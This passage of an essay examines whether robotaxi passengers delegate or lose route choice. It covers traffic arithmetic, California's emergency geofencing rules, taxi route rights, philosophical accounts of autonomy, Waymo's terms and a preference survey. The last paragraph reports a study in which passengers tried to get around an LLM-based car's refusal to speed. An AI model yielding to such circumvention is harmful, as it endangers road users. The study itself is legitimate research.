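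x(10 + x/5) + 20(100 − x) = 2,000 − 10x + x²/5

This is lowest when x is 25.

| Cars on the side street | Minutes on the side street | Minutes on the main road | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | **18.75** |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 75 | 25 | 20 | 23.75 |

*The lowest average is in bold.*

With 25 cars on the side street, nobody is worse off than when each car takes the fastest route for its own passenger, and 25 people each save five minutes. But each of the 75 passengers on the main road would gain by switching. If one of them did, the side street would take 15.2 minutes and she would save 4.8. The 25 people already there would each lose 0.2 minutes, a total of five minutes, which is slightly more than she gained.

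A delegate who served only her would switch her to the side street. An operator that runs all 100 cars can't do this for everyone, because the advantage shrinks with each car that moves and is gone once 50 are on the side street. She and the other 74 can each truthfully complain that the operator could have got them there in 15.2 minutes, but it could have done that for only one of them.

Whether the operator has served her or used her depends largely on how it chooses the 25. If it chooses at random, she has a one in four chance of a 15-minute trip and a three in four chance of a 20-minute trip, for an average of 18.75 minutes. Before she knows which road she will get, this is better for her than letting every car choose its own route. She gains nothing when she gets the main road, but over many trips she saves an average of 1.25 minutes per trip. It seems fair to say that the operator has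 served her, even on the days she gets the slower road.

Suppose instead that the operator always reserves the side street for customers on an expensive plan. She still arrives no later than she would if every car took the fastest route for its own rider. But the side street is fast only because she and others stay off it, and she never gets a turn. It is reasonable to say she is being used, even though she hasn't lost any time. *Regulating Robotaxis* recommends that regulators require fares to be transparent and "rider-neutral", and a similar rule for routes would prevent this kind of favouritism.

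A lottery ignores urgency. Five minutes matter much more to a passenger whose father is dying than to one who is answering messages. The operator could ask passengers whether they are in a hurry, but nearly all of them would probably soon say yes.

The benefit to passengers also depends on how many of the cars the operator controls. Suppose it runs only 60 of the 100, and the other 40 have human drivers who each take whichever route is faster. If the operator sends 25 cars down the side street and keeps 35 on the main road, human drivers will join the 25 until the side street also takes 20 minutes, and nobody will save any time. The operator saves its own passengers the most time by sending just five cars. All 40 human drivers will join them, and the side street will take 19 minutes, so five of the operator's passengers and all 40 human drivers will save a minute each. If the operator sent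 no cars, the human drivers would save two minutes each and its own passengers would save nothing.

With about 4,000 Waymos spread over 15 metropolitan areas, real traffic is much closer to this second case. An operator that slowed its passengers' trips to ease traffic would mostly be helping other people.

A city could get human drivers to cooperate by charging them to use the side street. *Regulating Robotaxis* considers this kind of toll on busy roads, called congestion pricing. If every driver valued five minutes at the price of the toll, cars would enter the side street only until 10 + x/5 + 5 = 20, which again gives 25 cars. At 20 cents a minute, the toll would be a dollar, and the city would collect $25 to spend on something useful. An operator would then have to decide whether to pay the dollar for its passenger, but it would no longer have to choose between her and the other 99.

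Fossa thinks collective benefits like these may sometimes justify giving passengers less control. If all passengers could fine-tune their own routes, traffic managers would be much less able to spread cars across the network. He also warns that central management could bring surveillance and become a target for hackers. His argument is strongest for a system that covers most of the traffic and shares the gains, and no operator runs such a system.

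### When officials close an area to robotaxis

Sometimes the route depends on emergency officials rather than the passenger or the operator. A law California passed in 2024 allows such officials, including police officers, firefighters and dispatchers, to order driverless cars out of an area. The state legislature acted after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about the cars. In 2023, cars operated by Cruise repeatedly blocked emergency responders in the city, and one collided with a fire engine.

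The official sends the company an "emergency geofencing message". A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, and the message can identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates. The company has two minutes after receiving it to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official must state how long the restriction will initially last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and can extend it if necessary, with no legal limit on the total length.

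The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records that the emergency provisions came into force on 1 July. A stricter earlier draft, California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025), would have barred driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Some commenters objected that this went further than the law, and the department agreed in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Under the final rule, a restriction ends when the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it.

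The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to get out. But according to the department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. A company whose cars break the restriction may have its permit limited or suspended.

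Officials can also direct a single car. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must answer officials' emergency calls within 30 seconds, and its remote staff must be able to immobilise a car or have it move as an official directs. A power cut that knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the need for this. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

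Suppose that, in the hypothetical ride, firefighters at the crash close part of route A to driverless cars for half an hour. The software removes A from the comparison, leaving B at 18 and the blocked route at 27, and the car takes B. The passenger gets the street she wanted, but her preference didn't affect the choice. If the closed area included her destination, the car couldn't take her there.

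Obeying such an order isn't disloyal to her, because she couldn't have overruled the firefighters herself and so had no such power to delegate. The case is more complicated if the order keeps out robotaxis but not other traffic, which is possible because a geofencing message applies only to driverless cars. A taxi with a human driver might then take her to her door while a robotaxi has to drop her several streets away. The operator still didn't choose the restriction, but it affects her only because she chose a robotaxi.

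### What a taxi driver has to do

Human taxi drivers also obey the police, and digital boundaries can apply to them too. The Los Angeles Board of Taxicab Commissioners requires ordinary taxi companies to be able to add geofenced areas and zones with special rules to their software. Human drivers and robotaxis differ mainly in how they respond when a passenger asks for a particular street.

In New York, the Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Yellow Taxi Passenger Bill of Rights* gives passengers the right to the most direct route or "the route of your choice". The city's administrative code describes this as a right to "direct the route taken". In Kansas, the Topeka Municipal Code's *Shortest convenient route to be taken* requires drivers to take that route unless the passenger directs otherwise, in which case "the directions of the passenger shall be followed". In England, Lichfield District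 Council's *Taxis complaints* states that drivers must comply with passengers' instructions, "such as the route".

Not every city explicitly requires taxi drivers to follow a passenger's instructions about the route. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) has a long list of duties for taxi drivers, which includes turning down the radio and ending phone calls when a passenger asks, but nothing about following route instructions.

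The woman in the hypothetical ride could have told a New York taxi driver to avoid the street with the building on it, and the driver would have had to comply even if she gave no reason. If the police had closed route B, their order would have overridden hers. In a robotaxi, the police still come first, but the operator's formula replaces her instructions.

These rules support the claim that the passenger had a choice of route to delegate. New York and Topeka give a taxi passenger a say in the route even though she doesn't own the car. This answers a sceptic who could object that the owner decides where a car goes and the passenger never had any say. Topeka makes an exception for passengers on its share-a-ride programme, which makes sense because one passenger can't fairly direct a car that is carrying others to different places. A robotaxi passenger who has the car to herself is more like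 the ordinary taxi passenger.

The sceptic could answer that the taxi passenger has this right only because a city granted it, and that robotaxi passengers have no equivalent. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger as someone who may summon a vehicle or enter a destination but has no role in operating it. But it also excludes strategic functions, such as choosing destinations and waypoints, from the driving task. A company could therefore let a passenger choose a waypoint on route B without making her the driver. She lacks a say over the route because of how operators have designed their services.

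### Whether the passenger has only bought a service

The contrast with taxis can also be turned into an argument against delegation:

1. A delegate accepts the principal's instructions about the matter she has delegated.
2. A robotaxi service accepts no instructions about the route.
3. So the service isn't the passenger's delegate in choosing the route, and she has only bought a ride.

The second premise is true, apart from the clumsy device of adding a stop.

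The first premise is too strong, because professionals often refuse instructions about method. A surgeon decides how to close a wound, even if the patient would prefer a different stitch, and an accountant may insist on using her own software. The patient and the client have still delegated decisions to them. Some taxi drivers see the route in the same way. According to TaxiPoint's *Why do some taxi drivers take offence to passengers suggesting a preferred route?*, drivers who have trained for years may take a suggestion as a challenge to their knowledge and skill. TaxiPoint also mentions that it can be unfair for a passenger who has agreed a fixed fare to ask for a much longer route. A robotaxi operator could refuse a long detour at a fixed fare for the same reason.

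The sceptic can reply that a professional at least hears the instruction before refusing it. If the patient says she is allergic to the suture thread, the surgeon will use a different one. The robotaxi's software has no way to receive a passenger's reason for objecting to a street, so it can't respond differently to a whim and a good reason.

This defect makes the operator a poor delegate for some passengers, but it doesn't show that the operator isn't a delegate. A patient under anaesthetic can't instruct her surgeon either, but the surgeon still decides on her behalf. She would have a much better reason to say the surgeon wasn't acting for her if the surgeon chose an implant because its maker paid a commission, without caring whether it suited her.

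The comparison with professionals also fits less well when a passenger cares about the route itself. For most passengers, the streets are only a way of getting somewhere, and an operator can refuse to discuss them, just as a surgeon can refuse to discuss stitches. But for the woman avoiding a violent former partner, staying off route A is part of what she wants from the trip. She is more like a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. A surgeon may decline to operate on those terms, but can't accept the patient and then ignore her refusal. The operator never learns of the woman's wish, so it doesn't knowingly ignore it, but it also can't defend route A to her as only a matter of technique.

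Delegation therefore differs from an ordinary purchase more in the purpose of the choice than in the right to give instructions. One test is whether the operator could tell the passenger why it chose a street and still honestly claim to be acting for her. "The other way was blocked" passes easily, while "A shop paid us to bring you this way" fails. "That turn is dangerous for you and for cyclists" passes because a decent delegate takes care not to injure other people. "We take turns using the side street, and today wasn't your turn" also passes if it is true.

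By this test, the passenger in the hypothetical ride clearly delegated the decision to leave the blocked street. Whether she also delegated the choice of A over B depends on what the 1.5 minutes stand for. If they reflect the real danger of a left turn, the operator acted on her behalf within limits that she should accept. If they mainly protect the company's reputation, she didn't delegate that choice and only received a service on the company's terms.

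## Whether handing over the route makes a passenger less self-governing

If the operator had good reasons for its 1.5-minute penalty, the passenger in the hypothetical ride did delegate the choice between routes A and B, but she may still have given up some self-governance by doing so. A man who lets his mother choose his clothes, his job and his wife has delegated all three decisions, but few people would say he runs his own life.

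### Governing oneself through a guide

The argument that the passenger has lost nothing has four premises:

1. She chose to leave the route to the car, and nobody made her do it.
2. The car takes her to a destination that she set.
3. She can stop relying on it.
4. Someone who picks a guide, gives it her own ends and can dismiss it is governing herself by means of the guide.

If all four are true, a passenger who leaves the route to the car governs herself as fully as one who plans it.

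Gerald Dworkin defended something close to the fourth premise. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he rejected the idea that self-governing people must do without direction from others. That idea would leave no room for loyalty or love, since a loyal friend lets somebody else's needs direct what he does. Dworkin thought that a man who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army isn't less autonomous for that reason alone. His autonomy depends on whether he can step back from the arrangement and either accept it or try to change it. A passenger on a 17-minute ride who has thought about robotaxis and likes them meets this standard at least as well as the monk, whose commitment is much longer.

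Luciano Floridi and colleagues take a similar view of machines in *AI4People* (2018), a set of recommendations on the ethics of AI. They hold that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to delegate, and should be able to take those decisions back. On this view, people can govern themselves by choosing what to delegate. An executive who leaves her travel bookings to an assistant makes fewer decisions about trains, but she chose to delegate them because they weren't worth her time.

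The first premise can't support much by itself. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom once and then has none left. Although he chose his master, he no longer governs himself. The passenger differs because she keeps her own ends and gets out when the car arrives, so the argument depends on the premises about her ends and about stopping.

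Both are only partly true of the woman in the hypothetical ride, because route A defeats one of her goals and she can't take back just the choice of street. The argument works for a passenger who only wants to arrive. In her case, it covers most of what she handed over, but not the choice of the one street she cares about.

### When a guide does better than one's own judgement

A person can choose a guide freely and still choose badly, and Joseph Raz's work on authority offers a way to judge the choice. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He was thinking mainly of governments and laws, and one of his opponents was the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff argued in 1970 that a rational person must always act on her own assessment of right and wrong. If so, she never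 has a duty to do something merely because an authority commands it.

Raz replied that obeying can be a way of acting on one's own reasons. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz set two main conditions. First, the person must follow the reasons that already apply to her better by obeying the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for herself.

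Raz's conditions concern when to let another's judgement replace one's own, so they are useful here even though a robotaxi doesn't give its passenger orders and she has no duty to approve of its route. In one respect the car leaves her less room than a law would, because she could choose to break a law.

On this ride, the software got her there five minutes sooner than staying in the jam would have, but seven minutes later than if she had chosen the route herself. The second comparison is probably fairer, since most people carry a phone that can show them the traffic.

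One bad ride doesn't settle the matter, because Raz's first condition concerns how she is likely to do overall. Suppose she makes 100 trips a year. On 95 of them, the car passes nothing she minds, and its route is on average three minutes faster than the one she would have picked. On the other five, it goes past the building and she is seven minutes worse off. Compared with choosing every route herself, she gains

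95 × 3 − 5 × 7 = 250 minutes a year

She would come out ahead as long as the car went past the building on fewer than 30 trips in 100.

Raz thought a person should follow a legitimate authority even when it makes a mistake, because she would lose the benefit of having a guide if she re-examined every instruction. An authority's directive therefore gives her an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons. On this view, if the software passes the test for routes in general, the passenger should accept route A, as a footballer accepts a referee's wrong call.

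But Raz also held that authority is piecemeal. A pharmacologist may have good reason to follow the law on most subjects but not on which drugs are safe, because she knows more about drugs than the legislators do. The passenger is not a traffic expert, but she knows one relevant fact that the software lacks. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls this "accidental expertise", or special information about a particular application of a rule. In Quigley's example, a government fighting a pandemic forbids travel between districts, and someone has a sick relative a few streets away, in another district, who can't get proper care. He knows nothing special about pandemics, and the government had to draw the boundary somewhere, but it seems wrong that he should stay at home.

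Quigley uses such cases against Raz. If an authority's power lapses whenever somebody has special information, people must examine each directive to find out whether they have such information, and an authority was supposed to spare them that work.

The woman in the hypothetical ride has an easier problem, because the building doesn't move. She could tell the software once, in advance, to avoid any route that goes past that address. If it followed that instruction, and she did no worse on the five awkward trips than if she had chosen the route herself, her gain would rise from 250 minutes a year to 285, and she wouldn't have to think about her route on any of the 100 trips. So Raz's test supports giving the software authority over her route with one exception, but the operator's app has no place to enter it.

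Other passengers couldn't list their exceptions beforehand, because their preferences change with the circumstances. Fossa's passenger, for example, avoids an unsafe neighbourhood except in an emergency. Quigley's own proposal may suit them better. He thinks people should obey good laws out of habit, acting automatically until a cue makes them stop and think. A passenger could likewise ignore the route until she recognised a street she disliked. But this habit protects her only if she can act on the cue, and a robotaxi passenger can't tell the car to take a different street.

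The yearly average can also hide a single very bad trip. Consider a woman who would rather lose five hours than pass the home of a violent former partner. For her, one trip down route A counts as 317 minutes, which is 302 more than route B. If the software saves her three minutes on each of the year's other 99 trips, she gains 297 minutes, which is less than she loses on that one trip. She may also reject the idea of measuring it in minutes. Placani raises a related difficulty for Raz's test, which gives no answer for people who can't rank the value of a better result against the value of deciding for themselves.

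Choosing the street themselves matters very little to most passengers. Placani illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who doesn't care about slides can leave the question to the board, but the board's authority might fail if deciding for herself were an important exercise of her autonomy. At the other extreme, *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* describes hypothetical studies showing that people are much more satisfied with spouses and jobs that experts have chosen for them. Many people would still want to choose their own spouses.

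The woman avoiding the building would be content to let the software set the route if it took her reason into account. But better information in the software wouldn't help a newcomer who wants to learn her way around the city by choosing her own streets.

Raz also requires that people be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions. A passenger knows when she arrived, but not how long the other route would have taken or how much weight the operator gave to left turns. Placani argues that people in this position often have reason only to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, which is weaker than believing that it is. Most passengers seem to treat the car this way, accepting its route because earlier rides went well.

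Even if Raz has an answer to Wolff, it may not show that a person can obey without losing any autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that Raz reconciles authority and autonomy only by letting one aspect of autonomy give way to another. This describes an ordinary robotaxi ride well. The passenger gives up a decision about streets and gets better at reaching the places she has chosen, which is usually a good exchange.

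### Danaher's three conditions

Danaher's version of Raz's conditions for autonomy, which Fossa applies to route planning, describes this exchange more precisely. Danaher's three conditions are rationality (choosing the right means to one's ends), optionality (having an adequate range of options) and independence. He wrote about algorithmic tools in general, such as those that recommend things to buy or watch. He thought they posed little threat to rationality but might well threaten optionality and independence, by filtering people's options or choosing for them.

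Automated route planning improves rationality if the passenger's purpose is simply to arrive quickly. Fossa adds that the system may match the passenger's purposes well at this general level but poorly in the details. He cites a 2010 hypothetical by Philip Nickel and colleagues about a driver who relies on her navigation system. The system's criteria don't reflect her changing needs. It leads her down a road she would not have taken and disrupts her plans. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, she could have ignored its directions.

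A passenger can reach more destinations but has less choice of streets than in her own car. She gains options overall if she doesn't care which streets she takes, but if she cares about one street in particular, the thousands of extra destinations don't make up for the lost choice.

The passenger's independence is at risk even if the penalty for left turns isn't manipulation, because she can't see how large it is or object to it. The same is true of many other systems she uses every day. Danaher calls the result "algorithmic micro-domination", in which software has power over a person in many small matters, none of which seems worth contesting.

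Fossa suggests letting users set their own criteria for routes, which would work for the woman's one blocked address. But other preferences change, so he expects there will always be some mismatch between what passengers want and what an automated car's software does.

### The case against letting others decide

Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* is the classic warning against relying on guides. Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blamed people for it if they have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. He admitted that immaturity is convenient, because a man who relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a doctor for his diet need not think as long as he can pay. Kant compared such people to children whose guardians keep them in a walking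 frame and warn them of the dangers of walking alone, although they would learn to walk after a few falls.

A car that finds the route for a fare would fit Kant's list. Most passengers could work out a route across town, and they pay so that they don't have to. That hardly shows a lack of courage, since they have only chosen to spend the time on something else. Kant also seems wrong to include the doctor. Someone with diabetes who follows her doctor's advice on what to eat is usually acting sensibly, for the reason Raz gave. If Kant has a good complaint, it is about people who no longer ask whether the advice suits them. A patient can question her doctor, but a robotaxi passenger can only ask a support line about the route.

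Kant, whose main concern was religion, thought that an officer should obey his orders and a citizen should pay his taxes, but that both should be free to criticise them in public. By this standard, a passenger can let the car choose the route and still be enlightened, provided she can find out how it chooses and say what she thinks of it.

Chiodo's suspicion that people let machines decide so that they can blame the machines comes partly from serving on a university committee that used software to assess colleagues' publications. The software wrongly classed some humanities articles as unindexed because its makers had trained it on scientific and technical ones, but the committee kept using it. She also concludes more generally that automation saves time but often fails on exceptions, which are common. The woman avoiding the building is one such exception.

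Chiodo finds the same wish to escape responsibility in a safety report that Waymo published in 2017. Waymo had found that people testing partly automated cars trusted them too much and stopped watching the road, so it set out to build fully automated cars, "allowing passengers to stay passengers". Chiodo objects that the company responded to people's neglect of their responsibility by relieving them of it entirely. But Waymo had a good reason, since a person who has stopped watching the road can't safely take over in a few seconds. The objection is also weaker for robotaxis than for private cars, because someone who would otherwise have taken a taxi was going to be a passenger anyway.

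Chiodo's larger fear is about where the habit leads, and she asks what will happen if people who let a search engine decide what they eat today let it decide how they vote tomorrow. The Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* gives a historical argument for the same fear. When the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville visited New England in 1831, he found townspeople who built bridges and founded schools without asking anyone's permission. In France, local projects needed approval from distant officials, and people had become used to depending on those officials. The Cosmos Institute concludes that people who habitually leave their judgement to experts, algorithms or majority opinion gradually lose the capacity for independent thought. Following Mill, it also argues that self-direction is part of a good life, so better results can't simply make up for losing it.

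The comparison with France is imperfect because a French villager couldn't repair a bridge without permission, whereas a passenger can walk, cycle or drive herself. The Americans also delegated a great deal. Once a town had organised a fire brigade, everyone else could leave fires to it. But the townspeople decided together what to hand over and to whom, while a passenger decides this alone, often without thinking about it. Finding out whether her judgement then gets worse would take experiments, because Tocqueville's observations can't show it.

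The fear that small delegations add up doesn't depend entirely on a loss of ability. Consider this argument:

1. Handing over one trivial decision leaves a person exactly as self-governing as before.
2. The same is true of the next trivial decision, and of every one after that.
3. So she could hand over all her trivial decisions and be exactly as self-governing as before.

Imagine a woman who lets software pick her meals, her music, her clothes, her streets and the order in which she answers her friends. She still decides whom to marry and what work to do. She is the opposite of Raz's man in the pit, who has only trivial choices. She governs herself better than he does, but most of her day follows somebody else's settings, and it is hard to believe that this makes no difference to how far she governs herself. People also learn what they like partly by making small choices, and they use that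 knowledge when they make large ones.

If the conclusion is false, the most likely mistake is the word "exactly" in the first premise. A single reroute slightly reduces a passenger's self-governance, by so little that she can reasonably ignore it. These small losses can add up, but they don't have to, because she can use the time she gains to exercise her judgement on something more important than a street, such as what to say to her sister. If she instead watches videos that another company's software has selected, she hands over a second decision.

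North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that driverless cars could, over time, leave people unable to make complicated decisions for themselves. It says that replacing human decisions with a machine's treats people like infants. But it also considers whether people who endanger others when they drive, such as those who are drunk or have certain medical conditions, might have a moral duty to use driverless cars. It also describes how much freedom the cars could give people who can't drive.

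### People who cannot drive

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), experts appointed by the European Commission recommended that automated cars protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and help them pursue a good life as they understand it. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that these two aims conflict.

If self-governance means control over driving decisions, cars that share control with a human driver support it better than fully automated ones. People express their characters and values in how they drive, for instance in how much room they leave a cyclist, and they lose that when the car makes all the decisions. But if self-governance means the freedom to pursue a good life, full automation supports it better. People could use their travel time as they liked and would have more choice about where to live. Most importantly, people who can't drive because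 of a disability or old age could travel by car on their own. Shared control wouldn't help them, since someone who can't drive usually can't take over from the software either.

A blind woman who depends on her brother for lifts can go out only when he is free, and he will know where she has been. With a robotaxi, she decides when to leave and whom to tell. She doesn't choose the route, but she gains control over whether she goes and where, which matters more to most people. The North Dakota University System notes that not having to ask neighbours and relatives is especially valuable in rural states without public transport, but so far robotaxis run mainly in large cities.

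Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that full automation could bring these gains, but they don't measure how many people have benefited. The gains depend on accessible design as well as driving software. A blind passenger has to be able to use the app and find the car at the kerb, and a passenger in a wheelchair may need a ramp. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that the gains probably won't happen if carmakers and technology companies design mainly for wealthy, able-bodied customers. Some people would also lose by full automation, because they enjoy driving and value the control it gives them.

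The conflict is real for steering and overtaking, but much less so for routes. Santoni de Sio and Fossa count the loss of timely decisions about routes among the drawbacks of relying on automated cars. But choosing a street doesn't require a driving licence or good eyesight. A blind passenger could tell the car to avoid Mill Street, as she could tell a taxi driver. She would need the app to read the route aloud, because she can't check it on a screen. An operator could offer full automation and still give passengers a say in the route.

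Santoni de Sio and Fossa also describe a third kind of autonomy, which people exercise together when they influence transport policy. They cite a complaint by David Collingridge, a critic of how societies control technology, that planners asked citizens where a new road should go but not whether they needed one. Similarly, robotaxi operators ask a passenger where she wants to go, but not how many extra minutes the car should take to avoid a left turn. Kant's citizen could pay a tax and argue against it in public because he knew how much it was, but a passenger who wanted to dispute that number of minutes would first have to get the operator to publish it.

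## Consent, override and exit during the ride

People often delegate decisions without knowing how they will be made, so a passenger can let the car choose her route without knowing how many minutes it adds to avoid a left turn. But the decision remains hers only if she has agreed to delegate it, can tell the car what matters to her, and can take the decision back, which during a ride may mean getting out.

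### What the passenger agrees to

A passenger can agree to let route-planning software choose her streets without understanding how it works, but she needs to know anything that might change her mind about booking. The woman in the hypothetical ride needs to know, for example, that the route on her screen may change after she sets off, that she can't refuse a street, and that the ride may end somewhere other than her destination.

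Waymo's app shows the planned route as a blue line, and Waymo warns on its freeway page that conditions may take a car off the freeway mid-trip. In its terms of service, Waymo (2023) says that the service may "function erratically or improperly" and that passengers may not always reach their destinations. The company may also suspend service in an area at its sole discretion. But the terms have no rule about who chooses the route, so the woman would have to infer from the lack of a button that she can't refuse a street.

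Waymo cut short Sam Schwartz's ride because of a planned protest, and he got a refund, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026). The terms had warned him in general that he might not arrive, but a notice when he booked would have been much more useful, if the company already knew about the protest by then.

According to another clause, the cars are not designed for emergencies, such as taking somebody to hospital for urgent care. This helps a person with chest pains. Whether the clause applies to a passenger whose father is dying in the hospital is less clear, since she doesn't need treatment herself, but it should make her wonder whether a robotaxi is the best choice for such an urgent trip.

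Riders accept Waymo's terms by tapping a button or just by using the service. Guests accept them by riding, and the account holder is supposed to make sure they agree. Changes to the terms normally apply immediately, and riding again counts as acceptance. The terms limit most claims to the price of the ride, but not claims for injuries caused by the company's negligence. Most disputes go to private arbitration unless the rider opts out by email within 30 days of first accepting the terms. A passenger therefore has little to gain from pursuing a complaint that the car took the wrong street.

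The terms also forbid riders from using instruments to collect non-public information about the service. A rider who systematically recorded her trips to work out the routing penalty for left turns might be breaking the terms.

A defender of the contract could say that the passenger is an adult who could have read the terms and taken a bus instead. That is a good reason to think she permitted the operator to drive her down route A, but a weaker one to think she made an informed decision to give up her say over the streets, because she can't learn from the contract that she is giving it up. She would learn more about this from one sentence on the booking screen, such as "The car may change its route, and you can't choose the streets", than from the entire contract.

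### When the design settles a moral question

Even a fully informed passenger may have to accept a moral choice that the car's designers have already made for her. The philosopher Jason Millar argued in 2015 that a technology can be its user's "moral proxy" when its design settles a moral question on her behalf. His best-known example is a car with one passenger approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls in the road. The car can continue and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. If engineers decide this in advance without consulting the passenger, Millar thinks they may be acting paternalistically, like a doctor who chooses a treatment without the patient's consent.

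The comparison with the doctor supports only part of this conclusion. A patient may refuse treatment because her own body and life are at stake. The passenger likewise has a strong claim to decide whether to sacrifice herself, but it is much harder to see why she should decide whether the child dies.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that all cars should have the same mandatory ethics setting. If people could choose their own, many would tell their cars to protect the passenger at the expense of everybody else, and others would follow for fear of being the only ones who didn't. Some invented figures for a passenger's risk of death in unavoidable crashes, per billion trips, illustrate the problem.

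| | Other cars minimise total deaths | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises total deaths | 4 | 7 |
| Her car protects her | **3** | **6** |

*Her lower risk in each column is in bold.*

Each person is safer if her own car protects her, whatever the others choose, so they all choose the selfish setting and face a risk of 6. A common setting would have given them all a risk of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each person therefore has a selfish reason to accept a rule that removes the choice, provided it binds everybody.

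Fossa observes that the debate about automated cars and autonomy has concentrated on crashes like these. Choosing a route is less dramatic, but the left-turn penalty also trades one person's interests against another's. Suppose, as before, that the penalty for each turn includes half a minute for the risk to the passenger and a minute for the risk to other people. Imposing the half minute on a passenger who would happily take the risk is paternalistic, but she can't accept the risk to cyclists and other road users on their behalf.

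If she could waive only the half minute, the penalty would fall to one minute a turn. Route B would then score 17, the same as route A, and even a slight preference could decide between them. Gogoll and Müller's argument supports a common setting for the remaining minute, because passengers who removed it would shift risk onto others. It doesn't justify stopping her from spending a few minutes of her own time to avoid a building.

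### Telling the car what matters

Waymo riders can set the temperature, legroom and audio in the app, and Waymo says their selections will be ready for every future ride. They have no similar setting for which streets the car takes. The voice assistant in some of Waymo's newer cars wouldn't help much with the route either. Waymo says the assistant has no access to real-time driving data, so it probably couldn't explain why the car had just turned.

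With a street setting, the woman could enter the building's address and how many extra minutes she would accept to avoid it. Fossa's objection that preferences change with the situation applies to any such setting. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a similar problem for cars that remember their users' preferences from trip to trip. Those preferences can become outdated, and the software has to decide which still apply. A saved setting therefore works best if the passenger can also overrule it during the ride.

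How much say do people want? Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked drivers about 14 functions of a car. They first held a two-hour online workshop with six experts, three from universities and three from industry. From its results they developed five levels of control and 12 characteristics that might affect which level people prefer, such as safety risk, privacy and urgency. The levels can be applied to the hypothetical reroute:

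| Level | Who does the task | What this would mean for the reroute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user, without help | She plans the detour herself |
| 1 | The user, with suggestions | The screen shows A and B, and she picks one |
| 2 | The system, with the user's approval | The car proposes A and waits for her to agree |
| 3 | The system, unless the user vetoes it | The car announces A and takes it unless she objects |
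| 4 | The system | The car takes A |

*Zepf and colleagues' five levels, with the reroute as an example.*

They then surveyed 126 people with driving licences, most of them in Germany. The average preferred level for "navigation control" was 1.72, between a suggestion and a proposal that needs approval, whereas a robotaxi reroutes at level 4. Only weather updates (2.77) and ambient lighting (2.48) averaged above 2. Starting a film had the lowest average, at 0.53. Participants could select more than one level for each function, and levels 3 and 4 together made up about a quarter of all selections.

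Safety explains part of the pattern. People tended to prefer lower levels for functions that they thought could cause danger, embarrassment or a loss of privacy, and higher levels for functions that could make them safer. But they were more willing to hand over overtaking (1.48) than changing the song (1.11), even though changing the song poses little danger. Zepf and colleagues suggest that people may want to remain in charge. Another possible reason is that people's tastes in songs differ, whereas most drivers want much the same thing from overtaking. Choosing a route can be like either task, depending on whether the passenger has personal reasons for preferring certain streets.

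These results apply only loosely to robotaxis. The participants were drivers, and the survey described no particular situation, so "navigation control" could have meant anything from entering a destination to choosing a detour. People who have already decided not to drive may want less say. The survey also measured which characteristics went with which preferences but did not collect people's reasons for their choices.

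The amount people differed is more useful to an operator. Differences between functions accounted for only 20% of the variation in preferred levels, and another 20% came from some people generally wanting more automation than others. The remaining 60% came from individual people's views about individual functions, along with random noise. Zepf and colleagues also trained software to predict the preferred levels from the 12 characteristics. On a standard measure of accuracy, the best model scored 42%, while predicting every level every time scored 37%. An operator therefore can't reliably guess how much say a particular passenger wants over her route and would have to ask her.

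Asking about every reroute would bother the many passengers who don't care, but a level 3 design mostly avoids this. The car could announce "Taking route A, two minutes slower but with easier turns" and offer a button to object, which passengers who didn't mind could ignore. The announcement would have to come well before the junction where the routes divide, since a car at 30 mph covers about 130 metres in ten seconds. Silence would be weak evidence of consent if the passenger was asleep, or if she was blind and the message appeared only on a screen. An operator could let passengers choose in advance whether to receive these announcements and whether the car should speak them aloud.

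### Passengers who argue with the car

A car that accepts instructions also has to refuse some of them. Feng discusses "agentic driving", in which the software reasons about goals, acts on them and adjusts to feedback, often by talking to the people in the car. Feng distinguishes three roles for a person in such a car: stating goals and preferences, discussing them with the car, and being ready to take over the driving. A robotaxi passenger can state and discuss preferences without ever having to be ready to drive.

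Feng cites a 2024 study by Annika Stampf and colleagues in which passengers negotiated with an automated car that used a large language model. Passengers could rate the conversation favourably and still try to get around the car's refusal to speed. Feng concludes that a passenger's satisfaction or agreement doesn't show that she has good reason to rely on the car.

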